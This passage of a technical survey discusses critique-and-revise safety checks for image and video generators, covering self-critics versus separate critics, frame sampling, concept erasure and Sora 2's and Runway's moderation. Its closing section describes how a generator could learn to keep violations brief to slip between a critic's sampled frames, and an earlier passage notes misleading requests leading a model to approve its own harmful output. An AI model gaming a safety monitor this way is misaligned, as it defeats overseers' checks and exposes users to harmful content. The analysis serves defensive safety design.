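### When the answer is text

Self-criticism against a written policy works much better when a model looks at pictures but answers in text. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer a question about an image, check the answer against a safety policy and write a revised answer. The user sees only the revision. GPT-5 drafted a policy for each category of harm, and people reviewed the drafts.

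A larger model wrote 5,000 examples for the smaller one to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward on the safety examples of

safety reward = 0.3 × (first answer is safe) + 1.0 × (revised answer is safe)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The average share of safe answers across five tests rose from 42.8% to 87.7%. Scores on general tests stayed about the same, although those tests don't show whether the model refuses harmless questions that merely look dangerous.

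In one test that hides harmful requests inside images, revision raised the share of safe answers from under 40% to over 90%. The model often failed to detect the harm in the question but detected it after writing the answer. Revising generated pictures could help in the same way.

Imitation alone raised the average share of safe answers from 44% to 90% on three tests of deliberate attacks, but it barely improved BAGEL's pictures in Fan and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that a model can always replace a bad text answer with a refusal or a more general answer, whereas a picture has to be edited or redrawn, and the new version can fail too.

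Reflection also makes answers longer. Weng and colleagues report answers 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those from similar safety methods. The answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's on one test and five times as long on another.

### Should the critic be a separate model?

BAGEL reached 84 on GenEval with self-criticism after training, compared with 79 when GPT-5.5 criticised the untrained version. GPT-5.5 accepted 67 of the 163 wrong first pictures without asking for an edit. These scores don't fairly compare self-criticism with outside criticism, because BAGEL had trained on prompts in the style of the test, with rewards from the same kind of detector that scored it, while GPT-5.5 had no such training.

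The two untrained versions make a fairer comparison. The editor repaired 27.6% of wrong pictures whether the critic was GPT-5.5 or BAGEL itself, although GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model. A better critic didn't help much when the editor was weak and the two hadn't been trained to work together.

A model that criticises its own pictures has an advantage because it can learn to write instructions that it is able to carry out. BAGEL scored 78 when Fan and colleagues trained only the part that writes, 73 when they trained only the part that draws, and 84 when they trained both. But the benefit may come from training the two parts together, in which case two separate models could gain from it too.

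The main argument for a separate critic is that a model may misunderstand the same things when it judges pictures as when it draws them. As a made-up example, suppose a generator breaks a rule in 4% of its pictures. If a separate critic misses 10% of these, rule-breaking pictures that get through make up 0.4% of all pictures. If the generator judges its own pictures and misses half of the violations, 2% get through. No test described here measures whether a unified model overlooks its own unsafe pictures more often than those of other models.

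A separate critic can also share the generator's blind spots, especially if the two models learned from similar data. But a developer can choose a critic with different training and test it on the generator's known failures.

A separate critic is also harder to mislead. A misleading request that leads a model to draw something harmful may also lead it to approve the result, because the request is still in its context. A developer can show a separate critic only the picture and the rules. But in cases like the removed hijab, the critic also needs the request or the original picture.

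In UniCorn, BAGEL trains on its own judgements, so it can reinforce a mistaken standard. Fan and colleagues avoid this by taking the reward from an outside program, so even their self-critic depended on a separate judge during training.

A self-critic doesn't need a second model in memory, but it still takes a lot of compute. BAGEL's three edits mean drawing four pictures for every request. Drawing four separate pictures with a version of BAGEL trained only on drawing, then letting BAGEL choose the best, scored 80, only four points lower. A small separate critic such as PolicyShiftGuard can be much quicker when only a verdict is needed.

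For a hosted product, it is sensible to use both the unified model and a separate critic. The unified model can repair its own pictures, since it has the best information about what it can draw, and the critic can screen the results before users see them. If the two often disagree, the developer also learns which mistakes the unified model can't detect in its own pictures.

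## What changes when the output is video?

Video makes every step of critique-and-revise harder, most of all the reading step. A critic can take in a whole image at once, but a one-minute clip contains more than a thousand frames, and the harm may lie in their order. If the critic misses a violation, the system cannot judge it, repair it or train on it.

### Harm that no single frame shows

A clip of a man helping a woman up from the floor seems to show him pushing her down when it is played backwards. Both versions contain the same frames, so a critic that scores each frame separately can't tell them apart.

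*TrajShield* (2026), a defence for text-to-video generators, distinguishes harm that is plain from the prompt and visible in single frames from harm that appears only as the clip unfolds. For harm visible in single frames, the risk is

frame risk = the largest value of S(v_t) over all frames

where v_t is frame number t, and S is 1 if that frame breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. One violating frame is enough to flag the clip. In the reversed clip, S may be 0 for every frame, so the frame risk is 0 as well.

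*VMDT* (2025) includes harm of this kind in a benchmark of 780 test cases for video generators, covering 13 categories of risk. Some cases use direct requests for harmful content, while others use innocent-looking prompts. The benchmark also covers rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Quickly alternating white and black frames can be dangerous, even though each frame is harmless on its own. A short program that tracks brightness should catch this, so detecting some video harms doesn't require a better vision-language model.

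Sound can change the meaning of a clip too. Footage of a queue outside a polling station is harmless until a voice falsely announces that voting has moved to tomorrow. A critic can check a transcript of the speech, but the transcript leaves out screams and gunshots, and it doesn't show whether the voice imitates a real person.

### What frame sampling misses

Vision-language models often receive only a few evenly spaced frames of a video. Suppose a one-minute clip has 24 frames per second, or 1,440 in all, and the critic gets 16 of them, one every 3.75 seconds. If a violation lasts L seconds and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the clip, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is roughly

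P = min(1, L / 3.75)

A one-second violation has a 27% chance of appearing in the sample, and a two-second violation 53%. If the clip lasts ten minutes and the critic still gets 16 frames, the chance for a one-second violation falls below 3%.

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing models can fail to mention harmful content in a video. Even when the sampled frames include a harmful one, it may be too small a part of the input to change the model's answer.

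PolicyShiftGuard takes 0.16 seconds to judge a single picture. At that speed, checking 16 frames would take under 3 seconds, and checking all 1,440 would take almost 4 minutes. Sampling one frame per second is a reasonable compromise, since it would take about 10 seconds and catch any visible violation that lasts at least a second, provided the critic recognises it.

Checking more frames also produces more false alarms. If a critic wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 1.6% of harmless clips after checking 16 frames and 76% after checking all 1,440. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, so the critic would tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. However many frames it checked one by one, the critic still couldn't tell the reversed clip from the original.

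### Critics for whole clips

Newer critics take in video and sound together. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that receives a written policy and any mix of text, pictures, video and audio. It returns a verdict, the categories of violation and a written critique explaining the verdict. This is close to what critique-and-revise needs, but the critique may not identify which seconds of the clip to change.

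In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two such critics, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 181,000 examples covering the same four media. The models first imitated examples to learn to reason before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and discouraged unnecessarily long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report that the models outperformed earlier critics on several benchmarks.

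Running a critic like this on every clip takes a lot of compute. *SafeLens* (2026) addresses this with fast and slow screening. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast check takes 0.5 seconds, a slow one takes 10, and one clip in ten needs both. The average is then 1.5 seconds per clip, rather than 10. In any two-stage design, though, a violation that the fast check misses may never reach the slow one. A fast check is probably most likely to miss brief violations and harm that emerges only over a sequence of frames.

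Many critics still can't process the whole output. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generators that produce video with sound, compares eight existing models with its own critic, PerceptGuard. Two of the eight accept only text. Three others accept text and still images, and received only the text in tasks that combined text with video.

### When the user supplies the first frame

Some video generators can animate a picture the user uploads. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a starting frame showing hands next to a knife. Depending on the prompt, the hands chop vegetables or the person hurts themselves. The benchmark tested Llama Guard on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the starting frames. Both did well on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, and Llama Guard did better because the harmful instruction was often in the prompt.

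The harm can also come from the picture. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), a simple CLIP-based critic that read only the prompt had a detection score of 0.75 when the prompt was unsafe and the picture was safe, but 0.50 when the prompt was safe and the picture was unsafe. Guessing would also score 0.50 if half the cases were harmful. Giving the critic the picture as well raised its score from 0.50 to only 0.56, so a weak critic may gain little from extra information.

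ConceptGuard identifies the unsafe concept, suppresses it in the prompt, and uses an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to remove it from the starting picture. Editing one picture before the generator runs takes much less computation than editing hundreds of frames afterwards. But the generator can still add a harmful movement that was in neither the picture nor the prompt.

### Steering and erasure over time

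Safety guidance and concept erasure carry over to video with fairly small changes, because many video generators also start from noise and remove it step by step. *CleanVideo* (2026) defines erasure by two goals:

new model(x, prompt with the concept) ≈ old model(x, prompt with a harmless substitute)

new model(x, any other prompt) ≈ old model(x, the same prompt)

Here x is the half-finished clip, and each model predicts how it should change next. The paper covers only visual concepts that have a reliable substitute or can be deleted. Clothing can replace nudity, but it is less clear what should replace a punch, since the arms, the fist and the other person are each harmless on their own.

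*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) compares three earlier methods on CogVideoX-2B, an open video generator. The table averages results for ten objects, including a church and a golf ball. SAFREE adjusts the encoding of the prompt. *T2VUnlearning* (2025) is an early erasure method designed for video. For the quality scores, higher is better.

| Method | Erased object still appears | Imaging quality | Motion smoothness |
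|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Negative prompt | 26.9% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| SAFREE | 14.6% | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% | 0.39 | 0.95 |

The methods that erase more also do more damage. T2VUnlearning lowered imaging quality by 29% but barely changed motion smoothness, so a developer who measured only smoothness would miss most of the loss. The averages also hide failures on particular objects. Golf balls still appeared 47% of the time with SAFREE, and churches still appeared 19% of the time with T2VUnlearning, compared with 3.5% with SAFREE.

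A clip also gives an erased concept more chances to reappear than a single image does. *FADE* (2026) shows a parachute and an English springer spaniel reappearing partway through clips made with earlier methods, which applied the same suppression to every frame. If a concept had an independent 1% chance of reappearing in each second, it would appear in almost 10% of ten-second clips, but averaging over frames would give a failure rate of only around 1%.

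FADE erases several concepts at once, whereas researchers had tested earlier video methods on one concept or category at a time. Part of the method rewrites the key and value matrices with a formula, as Unified Concept Editing does for images. FADE also covers phrases that describe the concept in motion, and varies the edit's strength from one denoising step to the next.

*Pulling The REINS* (2026) steers the model's activations during generation without changing its weights. A safety classifier helps find the single direction in the activations that best separates safe clips from unsafe ones, and the system pushes new clips towards the safe side. Because the direction depends on the classifier's labels, the steering probably won't prevent harm that the classifier can't recognise in a sequence. One direction may also be too few for several kinds of harm, since *When Safety Collides* found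 that different harms in images need different corrections.

### Sora 2 and animated pictures

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which generates video with synchronised sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on the prompt before generation and on the video afterwards. The output checks covered video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. As in OpenAI's image products, a reasoning monitor could block the result. Written descriptions may help with sequences, because a sentence such as "he pushes her over" can describe what happened between frames.

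To test the checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people trying to break the system. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 trained only to be helpful and graded the videos. The table shows how well the output checks handled these videos.

| Category | Violating videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
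| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These figures are impressive, and they measure recall directly, unlike the results for Images 2.5. Self-harm had both the highest recall and the most false alarms, which suggests a stricter threshold. But OpenAI doesn't separate harm visible in a single frame from harm that appears only in motion. Most of these categories include many violations that are visible in a still picture, so high recall is weak evidence that the checks could handle the reversed clip.

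Sora 2 handled consent better than concept erasure does. At launch it blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo, which let users control how others could use their likeness. The system could check a record of consent instead of inferring consent from the pixels, although it still had to recognise that a video showed a real person.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI set stricter rules for video than for images because of the added realism, motion and sound. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for developers'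 access.

OpenAI's image generator Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can make animated GIFs. OpenAI reports a recall of 77.7% for the checks it added for them, and it warns that violations in motion are hard to detect. That recall is well below Sora 2's, even though GIFs are silent and usually short. The two tests may have used very different material, so the gap doesn't show that the newer checks are worse.

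### Streaming removes the chance to revise

Runway is preparing generators that show a video while they are still making it. Its usual system checks the finished video before the user sees it, but with a live stream that is impossible. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes Runway's replacement:

1. Fast classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded material.
2. As the video streams, the system sends frames to a separate moderation model and halts the stream if it finds a violation.
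3. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check considers it as a whole, because a frame that looks fine alone can be harmful in context.

The moderation model, CoPE-B, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, which makes it fast. A review takes less than half a second on average, but half a second is 12 frames of video at 24 frames per second. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most serious material, but users who made borderline requests sometimes glimpsed prohibited nudity before the stream stopped.

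Critique-and-revise works only if nobody sees the first draft. When video is streamed, viewers see each frame before the system has finished checking it, so if the check finds a problem, the system can only stop the stream. After the final check, it could still repair the saved copy.

A short delay would restore some of the protection. If the stream ran one second behind the generator, most half-second reviews would finish in time to block a bad frame. But the delay would make an interactive video feel slower, and it wouldn't help with harm that takes ten seconds to unfold.

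### Repairing and learning from clips

Without streaming, revision is possible but difficult. To remove a hate symbol from a wall, an editor has to change the same patch in every frame as the camera moves, without making it flicker. If the harm is an action, such as a push, there may be no object to remove, and the editor has to change what happens. Regenerating the clip from a revised prompt is often simpler.

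A video generator could also, in principle, learn from a critic's verdicts. Runway says it trains its models after the main training run to avoid some kinds of harmful content, though McDowell doesn't describe the method. Scoring video would take much more computation than scoring pictures. If Microsoft had trained Lens on ten-second clips, its critic would have had to score more than 2 million frames, even at one frame per second, and the generator would also have had to draw all the frames in between.

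Missed violations would do more harm in training than in filtering. If a critic always checked the same 16 moments, a clip with a violation between them would earn the same reward as a clean one. The generator might then learn to keep violations brief instead of avoiding them. Checking random moments would make the gaps harder to exploit, but a critic that judges frames one at a time would still reward the clip of a man pushing a woman down as highly as the clip of a man helping her up.
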